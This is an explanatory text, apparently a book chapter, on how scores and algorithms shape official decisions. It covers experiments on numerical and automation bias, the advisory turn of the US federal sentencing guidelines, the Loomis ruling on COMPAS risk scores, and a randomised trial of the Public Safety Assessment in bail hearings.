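A forecast can accurately predict something that matters little. Burgess's table, for example, counts minor and major violations together in its final column. Among the men with 10 or 11 points who broke parole, more than half had committed only minor violations. A board mainly worried about serious crime would do better to use a different column, and improving the forecast's accuracy would not reveal this.

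The textbook chapter calls this a mismatch between target and goal. Designers often predict whatever an organisation already records, such as arrests rather than crimes. For example, an American healthcare system chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that developers had trained to predict healthcare costs, apparently assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, so they cost less, and the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. The chapter adds that if the healthcare system mainly wanted to save money, cost was the right target, and the proper objection is to its goal.

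The studies that Meehl started also compare a formula with one person's judgment, but a welfare office or university rarely leaves a decision to one person. Because people are inconsistent and biased, it has written rules, a duty to give reasons and some way to appeal. Replacing such an office with a formula may remove these protections along with the caseworker's errors. It is fairer to compare the rules a computer has derived from past cases with the rules people have argued over.

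Rules that people write after deliberation also have faults. The chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which often put veterans ahead of households with very high rent burdens. Helping those households seems closer to the purpose of housing assistance, but the authorities rarely explained their choice. To use a predictive formula, they would have had to state what they were trying to achieve. However, they would have found it harder to include several aims at once, such as need, deservingness and likely benefit.

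Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the common argument that machines should decide because people decide so badly. They think human and machine decisions differ too much for this comparison, since a machine relies on what someone has quantified and leaves out much of the rest. They also worry about decisions that people still make themselves, because people under pressure look for shortcuts and can use a number as one. Experiments can test whether people do use numbers this way.

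### The pull of a number

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In each experiment, people chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. In the first, one hotel was cheaper and the other had a better rating. Half the participants saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. The other half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of dollar signs. The information was practically the same, but the better-rated hotel was chosen 51.6 percent of the time when ratings were shown as numbers and 33.0 percent of the time when prices were.

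The table shows how often people picked an option when the feature in its favour appeared as a number, and how often they picked it when the competing feature did. The effect size, Cohen's h, measures the gap between two percentages. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Choice | Participants | Favourable feature as a number | Competing feature as a number | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
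| Better-rated hotel | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% | 0.38 |
| Intern with the better management grade | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% | 0.36 |
| Better-connected conference site | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% | 0.38 |
| Worker with the better maths score, for real pay | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% | 0.25 |
| Charity with better finances, real donation | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% | 0.62 |

The last row comes from a nationally representative American sample. In the experiment with real pay, participants hired another worker and earned money based on that person's score in a trivia quiz. Maths scores predicted the quiz results better than scores in a game about angles did. Participants who saw the angles scores as numbers gave them too much weight and earned 6 percent less than the others.

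An experiment on promotion most closely resembles an official's file. About 2,000 people chose between two software engineers, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay with the company. When both qualities were described in words, 32.7 percent chose the engineer more likely to advance. When both were given in numbers, 27.9 percent did, not a significant difference. The share rose to 44.2 percent when only the chance of advancement was a number, and fell to 21.8 percent when only the chance of staying was. Vagueness cannot explain the result, because the researchers had told everyone exactly what the words meant, for example that "almost certain" stood for 95 percent.

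Chang and colleagues think that people rely on numbers because numbers are easy to compare. In one test, participants chose between two plans for a park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. With simple scores such as 75 out of 100, 84.1 percent chose the more beneficial plan when benefit was given as a number, compared with 75.0 percent when efficiency was. With awkward but equivalent scores such as 51 out of 68, the preference for the numerical feature disappeared. The preference was stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, but actual mathematical ability made no difference. In a separate experiment about restaurants, participants did not consider a feature more important just because it appeared as a number.

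This mechanism differs from Porter's, since nobody in these experiments was under suspicion or needed to justify a choice. It is not strictly deference either, because the participants did weigh the options, but they gave the numbers extra weight. A caseworker who reads a risk score next to two pages of notes about a family might do the same without believing that the score is especially trustworthy. The promotion experiment suggests that presenting the competing considerations in the same form would partly remedy this. Where that is impossible, Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* reports the researchers' advice to stress how large the unquantifiable considerations are.

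A number can influence even people who know it means nothing. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked 52 German lawyers to roll a pair of dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either three or nine. Lawyers who rolled nine imposed sentences of about eight months on average, compared with about five months for those who rolled three. This effect of an earlier number on a later judgment is called anchoring. It may also affect a judge who sees a score before reading the file, even if the judge thinks the score is worthless.

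### The pull of a machine

None of those numbers had the authority of coming from a machine. To study the effect of that authority separately, researchers must either vary the source of advice while keeping its content the same, or compare people who have a machine's help with people who don't.

Early evidence for automation bias came from simulated flying. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students watch a set of reliable gauges. Half of them also had a computer that usually alerted them to problems but sometimes failed to. When it failed, students with the computer noticed 59 percent of the problems, compared with 97 percent for students without it. The gauges showed the problems the computer missed, but many students had stopped checking them. Workload could also explain this result, without any reverence for machines,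 because people busy with several tasks will reasonably check less when an aid is usually right.

Other experiments found the opposite tendency. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast how well applicants would do in business school. Participants could then tie their bonus to their own forecasts or to those of a statistical model. In the first study, with 361 participants, roughly two-thirds of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had seen its forecasts and errors, although it had done better than the human forecasters. People forgave human errors more readily than the model's. In later work, the same researchers found that participants accepted an imperfect model much more often if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a small amount. Giving people limited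 power to override a score may therefore make them rely on it more.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reached a different result in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone saw the same advice, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

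weight of advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who guesses 70 kilograms, receives advice of 80 and changes the guess to 75 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 for advice said to come from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice said to come from people, a small to medium effect (Cohen's d of 0.42).

The two results are compatible because the situations differed. Dietvorst's participants turned away from a model after watching it make mistakes, and the alternative was often their own forecast. Logg's participants had seen no mistakes, and the alternative was a stranger's opinion. Accuracy alone does not explain whom people followed in either case, because Dietvorst's participants abandoned the better forecaster and Logg's had no evidence about which adviser was better. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek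 and colleagues (2018) also note earlier research in which experts relied too much on intelligent systems in some cases and distrusted them in others.

Professional standing also seems to affect how much people use advice. Logg and colleagues found that American national security professionals relied less than laypeople on advice from either algorithms or people, and were less accurate as a result. This fits Porter's view that secure experts prefer their own judgment, but it is also a reason to be cautious about trusting that judgment.

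Most of these participants were students or online volunteers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc extended the question to government in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a personnel decision about teachers at a school, using a prediction of the teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert and other evidence that conflicted with it. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

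The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated this null result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a negative prediction more often when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. This pattern, called selective adherence, was similarly strong when the advice came from a human. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants neither followed the algorithm more than human advice nor showed selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently exposed discrimination by Dutch authorities, had made officials more alert.

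These null results are important but narrow. Officials were not measurably more likely to follow an algorithm than an expert who gave the same advice, but they may still follow both too readily. The experiments also left out the backlog of cases and the supervisor who asks why an official ignored a warning. If officials defer more in a real office than in a survey, these pressures are a more likely cause than awe of computers.

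Porter's thesis depends on the public's attitude, since it holds that officials adopt fixed procedures to satisfy suspicious outsiders. Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, surveyed 793 students in Switzerland about letting AI decide cases in criminal courts. Their approval depended both on the impersonal application of rules and on the capacity to understand people's feelings and motives. Students who valued contact with other people were especially troubled by a lack of empathy. A court that adopts a machine to look impartial may therefore gain some people's trust and lose that of others.

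### Confidence in words and in numbers

Officials increasingly get advice as text from a language model, often without any score, but the text can still express doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search tool. Participants agreed with the tool less and got more answers right when its responses expressed uncertainty in the first person. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect.

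Fluent text can also make people more confident in a model than its accuracy warrants. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between estimated and actual accuracy shrank when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

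Neither experiment compared a phrase with the equivalent percentage, so they cannot show which one people trust more. The work of Chang and colleagues suggests that if a caseworker is choosing between two options and a model writes "95 percent" about one feature and "likely" about another, the percentage will probably count for too much. If the whole assessment is in words, no feature has that advantage, because there are no numbers to compare.

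Prose may still persuade, but it does so by sounding knowledgeable and complete, which is closer to how an expert gains trust than to how a formula does. Its influence is also harder to track. When an official departs from a risk score, the agency can record the override and later check whether the official or the score was right. An official who reads a model's three-page summary of a case may adopt its emphasis and omissions without being given a recommendation to accept or reject.

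## The US federal sentencing guidelines, from binding to advisory

Since 1987, US federal judges have used a table that turns a crime and a criminal record into a range of months in prison. For the first seventeen years, they had to sentence within that range in all but unusual cases. Then the Supreme Court made the table advisory. The table, the judges and the crimes stayed much the same, so the change offers a rare chance to see what happens when a number loses its legal force.

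### Why Congress wanted a table

Before the guidelines, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and higher courts rarely reviewed the choice. The usual justification was that rehabilitation required giving judges and parole officials the freedom to fit the punishment to the offender. *Sentencing Guidelines*, a chapter on the reform movement, describes how that justification lost support as researchers found that similar defendants received very different sentences.

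The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 set up the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines that would treat people with similar records and similar conduct alike. Both prosecution and defence could now appeal against a sentence. As Porter would expect, suspicion of personal judgment had led to a rule, but Congress imposed it on the judges, who had not adopted it to defend themselves. Judges had life tenure and high standing, and many disliked being treated as automatons.

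### Turning facts into months

The sentencing table has 43 rows, called offence levels, for the seriousness of the crime and six columns for the criminal record. Each of its 258 cells contains a range of months. After conviction, a probation officer works out the row and the column, as the criminologist Mona Lynch explains in *The Narrative of the Number*. Points for earlier sentences determine the column. A prison sentence of more than thirteen months counts for three points, a shorter one of at least sixty days for two, and most other sentences for one. Sentences stop counting after ten or fifteen years. Because the points depend on the punishment imposed, a person whose earlier judge was severe can have more points.

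Federal parole officials had used a similar points system since the early 1970s to predict who would reoffend. The Commission adopted it almost unchanged, so one axis of the sentencing table is a rough risk score.

An invented case shows the calculation under the rules in force since 1 November 2026. A bookkeeper pleads guilty to wire fraud that cost her employer $180,000. She has two earlier convictions recent enough to count, and was sentenced to eighteen months in prison for one and probation for the other.

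| Step | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | Starting level | Level 7 |
| Loss above $150,000 but not above $200,000 | Add 8 | Level 15 |
| Adjustment for accepting responsibility | Subtract 2 | Level 13 |
| Earlier sentences | 3 points + 1 point | Category III |
| Row 13, column III | | 18–24 months |

If the judge had sentenced her a day earlier, the same loss would have added ten levels. Her range would have been 24 to 30 months, or 21 to 27 if the prosecutor had asked for a further reduction available from level 16 upwards. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the dollar amounts because prices had risen by 36 percent since the last adjustment. That increase would have moved the old threshold of $95,000 to about $129,000, but the Commission rounded it to $150,000, the nearest multiple of $50,000. A person who stole $140,000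 now gets two levels fewer because of the rounding alone.

### A ruling about juries

While the table was binding, a judge could leave the range only for a circumstance the Commission had not adequately considered. Courts set a very high bar for this, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Sentencing in a Post-Booker World*. Judges also decided many of the facts that raised the offence level, and had to find only that those facts were more likely than not to be true. In Freddie Booker's case, the jury's findings allowed at most 21 years and 10 months for a crack cocaine offence. The judge found that Booker had dealt in a much larger quantity than the jury had found and had obstructed justice, and sentenced him to 30 years.

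In *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that this system violated the right to a jury trial. As a remedy, a differently composed majority made the guidelines advisory rather than requiring juries to find the extra facts. Judges still had to calculate the guideline range and "consult" the guidelines, but they no longer had to follow them. Bissonnette (2006) points out in *"Consulting" the Federal Sentencing Guidelines After Booker* that the opinion did not explain what "consult" meant.

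The justices changed the legal force of the table's numbers for a reason unrelated to their quality. They did not find that the table produced bad sentences or that judges could do better. The change is therefore useful for comparing explanations of why judges defer to the numbers.

### What it costs to depart

Four later decisions settled how judges must treat an advisory range. In *Rita* (2007), the Court let appeal courts presume that a sentence within a correctly calculated range is reasonable. The sentencing judge may not make that presumption, but a judge who follows the range in an ordinary case can usually explain the sentence briefly. Exum notes in *Why March to a Uniform Beat* that several scholars opposed the presumption. Their worry is understandable, since a busy judge has a reason to prefer the sentence that is easier to defend on appeal.

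*Gall* (2007) gave judges who depart from the guidelines much more protection from reversal on appeal. Brian Gall had left an ecstasy-dealing group years before his arrest and rebuilt his life. His guideline range was 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him probation. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It said that a judge must calculate the range correctly, consider the person individually and give reasons, which must be fuller for larger departures. An appeal court may not require extraordinary circumstances for a sentence outside the range, and it must defer to the judge's assessment even if it would have chosen a different sentence.

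On the same day, in *Kimbrough*, the Court allowed judges to reject a range because they disagreed with the policy behind it. At the time, the guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like a hundred grams of powder cocaine. A judge could now reject that ratio without showing that the defendant was unusual.

The fourth case, *Peugh* (2013), involved a bank fraud committed when the range would have been 30 to 37 months. By the time of sentencing, the Commission had raised the range to 70 to 87 months. The government argued that using the new range did not increase the punishment retroactively, because the judge was free to ignore it. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a higher range makes a higher sentence significantly more likely even when the range is only advisory. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* accordingly describes the guidelines as both a starting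 point and an anchor.

Judges have to explain every sentence, but a sentence within the guideline range needs less explanation than one outside it. The difference would be greater if appeal courts closely scrutinised sentences outside the range.

### How often judges follow the range

The U.S. Sentencing Commission counted about 65 percent of federal sentences within the guideline range in fiscal year 2002. In 2003 Congress restricted downward departures and told appeals courts to review them afresh, and the share rose to about 72 percent by early 2004. It fell to about 62 percent in the year after *Booker*. The Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* gives 48.6 percent for 2016, a low of 41.9 percent for 2022 and 51.5 percent for 2025.

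Each of these movements came with a change in how hard it was for judges to depart from the table and defend the departure. Accuracy and workload explain them poorly, because the table did not suddenly become a better or worse guide to justice in 2003 or 2005, and *Booker* gave judges no extra time. Judges with life tenure have little reason to fear dismissal, but they may dislike being reversed or criticised by Congress.

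The 2025 figures also show why a simple override rate misleads:

| Sentence in fiscal year 2025 | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range | 33,979 | 51.5% |
| Below it, with the prosecution proposing or agreeing | 16,636 | 25.2% |
| Below it, without the prosecution proposing it | 12,282 | 18.6% |
| Above it | 3,139 | 4.8% |

Almost half of the sentences were outside the range, but in a quarter of all cases the prosecution had supported a lower sentence, often because the defendant had helped investigators or pleaded guilty under a fast-track programme. Judges went below the range without the prosecution's support about four times as often as they went above it. If they mainly feared blame for releasing someone who then committed a crime, they should have gone above the range more often than below it. Many of them may think the ranges are too high, and their tenure lets them act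 on that view.

The mix of crimes also affects the overall share of sentences within the guideline range. Immigration cases made up more than a third of the 2025 caseload, and 69.8 percent of those sentences were within the range, compared with 29.0 percent for drug trafficking. Without immigration cases, the overall share would have been about 40 percent. The rise since 2022 may therefore be partly due to the kinds of cases prosecutors brought.

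Local practice matters too. Judges stayed within the range in 76.4 percent of cases in the Western District of Texas and 11.8 percent in the Northern District of California. Those courts hear different cases, but rates also varied widely within Georgia, from 75.0 percent in the southern district to 35.1 percent in the northern one. Lynch's *Booker Circumvention* (2019) examines how lawyers and judges in different places adapted differently to the same ruling. An official's freedom to override a recommendation may depend partly on what local colleagues consider normal.

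### The written exceptions disappear

For twenty years after *Booker*, judges could sentence outside the range through a departure or a variance. Departures relied on exceptions written into the guidelines manual, such as one for cases where the criminal-history category badly understated a person's record. For a variance, judges used the broader factors that Congress lists in the sentencing statute, such as the person's history and the need for deterrence. The manual told judges to calculate the range, consider departures and then consider a variance. The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect* (2025) reports that courts had come to routinely skip the departure step.

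On 1 November 2025 the Commission removed the departure step. Judges now calculate the range and then weigh the statutory factors. The offence levels, criminal-history points and table stayed in place, and reductions for helping prosecutors remained in another form. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* explains that departures had steadily declined as judges relied more on variances. In the last fiscal year under the old process, 1.4 percent of all sentences were downward departures that the prosecution had not proposed, 0.4 percent were upward departures, and 31.2 percent were variances.

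In Daston's terms, the Commission made a thick rule thinner. It had tried to foresee the exceptions and write them down, but judges preferred to describe exceptions themselves. The new process is simpler and leaves judges as free as before. However, reasons that judges give in the statute's general language may be harder to compare across cases than reasons tied to a specific exception in the manual.

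### Arguing with numbers

Lynch watched more than 300 court proceedings in drug cases in four federal districts between 2012 and 2014, and interviewed 75 people, mostly lawyers and judges. She focused on the criminal-history score because it should be the least disputable part of the calculation. Both sides receive the probation officer's report before the hearing and can object, and the judge settles any dispute in open court. Lawyers often disputed the offence level. They seldom disputed the number of history points, since court records document the earlier convictions, but they did argue about what those points showed about the defendant.

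One defendant, whom Lynch calls Neal Deland, had sold 5.5 grams of crack to an undercover officer. His earlier convictions put him at level 29 in Category VI, with a sentencing range of 151 to 188 months. After a scandal at a state drug laboratory, a court canceled two of those convictions, and his range dropped to 24 to 30 months. A general cut in offense levels for drug crimes then lowered it to 18 to 24 months.

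The prosecutor complained that neither Deland nor his crime had changed, and asked for 72 months. His 25-page memorandum began Deland's criminal history with a schoolyard fight at age thirteen. At the hearing he also presented traffic offences as evidence of contempt for the law. The defence lawyer, who would normally have attacked the guidelines, defended them and asked for 24 months. He told the court that Deland had been abandoned by his mother as a newborn and had recently been doing well at college. The judge imposed 48 months.

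In another district, where judges remained loyal to the guidelines, Lynch followed the case of an ailing elderly man she calls Franklin Samuels. Samuels had given his son the name of a heroin supplier, and the son had sold one gram to an informant. Samuels's guideline range was 8 to 14 months. The prosecutor wanted to count convictions up to forty years old and move him from criminal history Category II to Category V. The judge went further, to Category VI. He also raised the offence level from 10 to 15, although nobody had asked him to and he did not explain the figure. The new range began at 41 months, and the judge imposed 48.

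The judge decided that Samuels needed a much longer sentence, then found a cell in the sentencing table that contained it. The Army engineers could justify a dam by estimating its benefits generously, and a judge can adjust an offence level in much the same way. Lynch concludes that the score more often started debate about a defendant's character than settled it.

She picked these cases to illustrate ways of arguing, so they don't show how common such sentences are. In Deland's district, judges departed upwards in only about 1 percent of drug cases even after the laboratory scandal. But the two cases do show that discretion can hurt the defendant, since Deland and Samuels would both have served less time if their judges had followed the table.

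As a student in the 1990s, Lynch saw parole staff evade a scoring requirement less openly, as she describes in CASTAC's *Rule of Law by Machine*. The staff had to grade each person from 1 to 3 for risk and again for special needs, but the intern who trained her explained that everyone was a 2-2. The officers despised the form and relied on their own intuition, while anyone reading the files would think they had assessed each person. Samuels's judge at least had to announce his changes in court, where the defence could hear them and prepare an appeal.

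### Judgment regained, or a lasting anchor

Some observers think *Booker* restored judgment to sentencing. Amy Baron-Evans, a lawyer for the federal public defenders, considers the advisory system a success and rejects proposals to make the table more binding again. Judges impose many sentences below the range and can say that a guideline is bad policy, which supports her view.

The opposite reading is that judges still start from a number they would not have thought of themselves and decide how far to move from it. They must calculate it first, and lawyers then argue by reference to it. In the experiment by Englich and colleagues, rolling loaded dice influenced the sentences German lawyers chose. *Challenging Sentencing Guidelines With Comparable Cases*, an article from the American law firm Carlton Fields, suggests that the guidelines have a similar effect. But a guideline range, unlike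 a dice roll, contains relevant information, so moving towards it may be reasonable.

Counting the sentences that fall within the range can't show which of these readings is right. A judge might have given the bookkeeper 20 months without any table, and that sentence would count as compliance even though the table had no influence on it. Another judge might depart from the range and give her 15 months, but still be anchored to it because 18 seemed the natural place to start. Deland's 48 months was double the top of his range, but the table may still have influenced it, because 48 was halfway between the two lawyers' requests and the defence had taken its figure from the table.

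A more informative test would track sentences when the guideline range changes but the conduct stays the same. The 2026 change in the fraud thresholds allows this comparison. Average sentences for losses of about $180,000 should fall by some months if judges start from the table, but barely change if they weigh each fraud independently. Even a fall would leave some doubt, because judges may reasonably agree with the Commission that inflation has made the same loss less serious.

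The evidence so far fits the view that the guidelines still anchor sentences, but less strongly than they once did. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, found that judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less anchored to the guidelines than colleagues who had worked under them when they were binding. Both groups had to calculate the same ranges, so the longer-serving judges' habits probably account for part of the guidelines' influence.

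### The price in consistency

Yang's main finding, which defenders of a binding table cite, is that differences in average sentence length between judges in the same courthouse had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. She linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them. Courts assign cases to judges at random, so over many cases the judges in one courthouse should receive similar defendants. If one judge's sentences are much longer on average than another's, the likely cause is the judge. A defendant's punishment had therefore come to depend more on which judge was assigned to the case, which was the complaint that had led to the 1984 Act.

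The binding table had not removed unequal treatment, however. Lynch cites studies that found differences by race and by place throughout the mandatory years, and lawyers soon learned to get around the rules while appearing to comply. Prosecutors could also choose charges that carry a mandatory minimum sentence, which still overrides the guidelines. The Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *Judicial Discretion Lit Review* quotes research concluding that judges' discretion probably reduces racial disparities under the federal guidelines, and that mandatory minimums shift power from judges to prosecutors. Racial disparities can therefore shrink even when sentences vary more from judge to judge.

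Some federal crimes have no guideline, so Merchant (2025) could compare sentences with and without guidelines for the same offences and similar offenders. Without guidelines, judges tended to give harsher and more varied sentences. Some parents convicted of child endangerment received two years and others fifteen, even after an adjustment for severity. For repeated drunk driving without an accident, the median sentence was about a year, but two Black men received ten years while other offenders received probation. Guidelines thus appear to restrain judges even when judges are free to reject them, in these cases by making sentences less severe.

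The Commission now also offers judges an online tool, the Judiciary Sentencing Information resource, which shows the average and median sentences of defendants with similar characteristics. A judge can use it to see whether colleagues usually follow a range or consider it too high, which might bring sentences closer together without making the guidelines binding again. But those colleagues had to calculate the guideline range before they chose their sentences, so their average is not an independent check on the range.

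## Risk scores in American criminal courts

Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sent to prison, could not check the risk score in his file the way a federal defendant can check a judge's arithmetic against the sentencing table. The company behind the score kept its method secret. His appeal led to the best-known American ruling on such scores, which limited how judges may use them. Field studies show how judges use them in practice.

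### Eric Loomis and a secret method

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them.

Before the sentencing hearing, a corrections officer wrote a report on Loomis's background and attached a COMPAS assessment. The company Northpointe had designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for pretrial risk, the risk of any new offence and the risk of a violent one. Loomis scored high on all three.

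The report stated that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. But the prosecutor told the judge that they were factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process because he could not check its accuracy, it described a group when he was entitled to an individual sentence, and it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in an opinion by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley.

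She answered the objection about secrecy by pointing out that Loomis had the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including his twelve earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answer. But he could not find out how much each arrest counted, so he could not contest the method.

Bradley relied on the judge's discretion to address the scores' use of group data. She quoted the corrections department's warning that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high violence score, even without a violent offence. The department expected its staff to disagree with a score in about 10 percent of cases, and Bradley expected judges to use similar discretion.

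The dispute over how COMPAS used sex shows how little the court and the parties knew about the tool. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. The court held that taking sex into account makes the scores more accurate, but it did not establish which side was right.

### Considering a score without relying on it

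Under the ruling, a judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. But a judge may consider the score when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, assessing whether supervision would be safe, or setting the conditions of supervision.

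These rules are hard to apply together. A judge who concludes that supervision would be unsafe will usually choose prison, so a score that influences the judgment about safety also influences the decision to imprison.

At a later hearing, the trial judge said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his other findings and that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. He may have been right, but people cannot easily know what they would have decided without a number they have already seen. A defendant who claims a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, and here the main evidence was the judge's own account.

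Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. She explained that they may weigh the score with other factors but not depend on it. The distinction makes sense in principle, but an appeals court has only the transcript, and a judge who depended on the score can give the same reasons as one who merely weighed it.

### Five warnings

The court also required a written notice in every pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score. Besides the limits on use, the notice should include five cautions:

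1. Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
2. The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk.
4. The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring as populations change.
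5. Northpointe developed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Loomis's own sentence stood, but his unsuccessful objection changed the reports that judges would read about later defendants.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and had received few answers. They had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She wanted judges who use such a tool to discuss its strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also cited a study in which a model using only a person's sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests performed as well as COMPAS. That result fits Dawes's findings about simple formulas.

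*State v. Loomis*, a comment on the case in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the warnings are unlikely to correct a judge's use of the score. They encourage doubt without indicating how much is justified. The warning about minorities, for example, mentions "questions" but names no study. ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, though Northpointe disputed the analysis. A judge who reads only the warning cannot tell how much to discount a Black defendant's score, if at all, and may discount it too much.

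The comment adds that most judges are unable to evaluate the tool and are under pressure to use it. Some states require risk assessments at sentencing, and prominent legal bodies endorse them. A high score may also anchor a judge's decision without the judge noticing. The comment favors excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until researchers have tested them more thoroughly.

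The Loomis case supports this scepticism about warnings. The report already carried an instruction not to use the scores to decide on imprisonment, yet the prosecutor and the judge both cited them on that question. A notice could still help a defence lawyer who wants to challenge a score, even if it doesn't change how the judge thinks. The claim that judges feel strong pressure to follow scores is a separate factual matter, and most of the evidence on it comes from bail hearings.

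### The Public Safety Assessment

Bail is easier to study than sentencing because judges have a narrower task. They mainly predict whether an arrested person will return to court and stay out of trouble until trial, and the court soon learns whether the people it released did so. Many American counties make this prediction with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the tool that Anne Milgram's team built. Its formula is public, and it doesn't require an interview.

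The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine inputs: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, any earlier misdemeanour convictions, felony convictions and violent convictions, missed hearings in the past two years, older missed hearings, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. It does not use race or sex. The tool calculates one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of new crime, each on a six-level scale, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of new violent crime.

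The score for the risk of missing court uses simple arithmetic. A pending charge, an earlier conviction, and a missed hearing more than two years ago each add one point. One missed hearing in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. A man with an earlier conviction and one recent missed hearing has three points, which puts him at level 4 of 6.

A second formula then combines the scores with other information, such as local resources, to produce a recommendation. This step involves a policy choice, because two counties can accept the same forecast and disagree about whether that level of risk justifies bail.

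The forecasts are moderately accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in courts, cites an earlier review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. The tools had an area under the curve of between 0.64 and 0.73. This is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to fail than to one who does not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect forecast 1.

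### A randomised trial in Dane County

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person go without depositing money. The judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation in only half of the cases, selected at random, but for the rest the researchers could still calculate what the tool would have recommended.

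The judge went against the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases, and in those cases the recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have happened without it.

To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with missing information. When a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Random selection helps because both halves should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. The judge either releases such a person correctly or demands bail unnecessarily:

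people who would not reoffend = correct releases + unnecessary cash bail

Suppose there are 750 such people in every 1,000 cases. If the judge correctly releases 550 of them without the tool and 560 with it, the number of unnecessary bail decisions falls from 200 to 190. The researchers don't need to know the total of 750, because the number would fall by ten whatever the total was.

Across 1,891 cases, the recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong about whether a defendant would commit a new crime, overall or within any group by race or sex. The judge also did not reliably identify which recommendations to reject.

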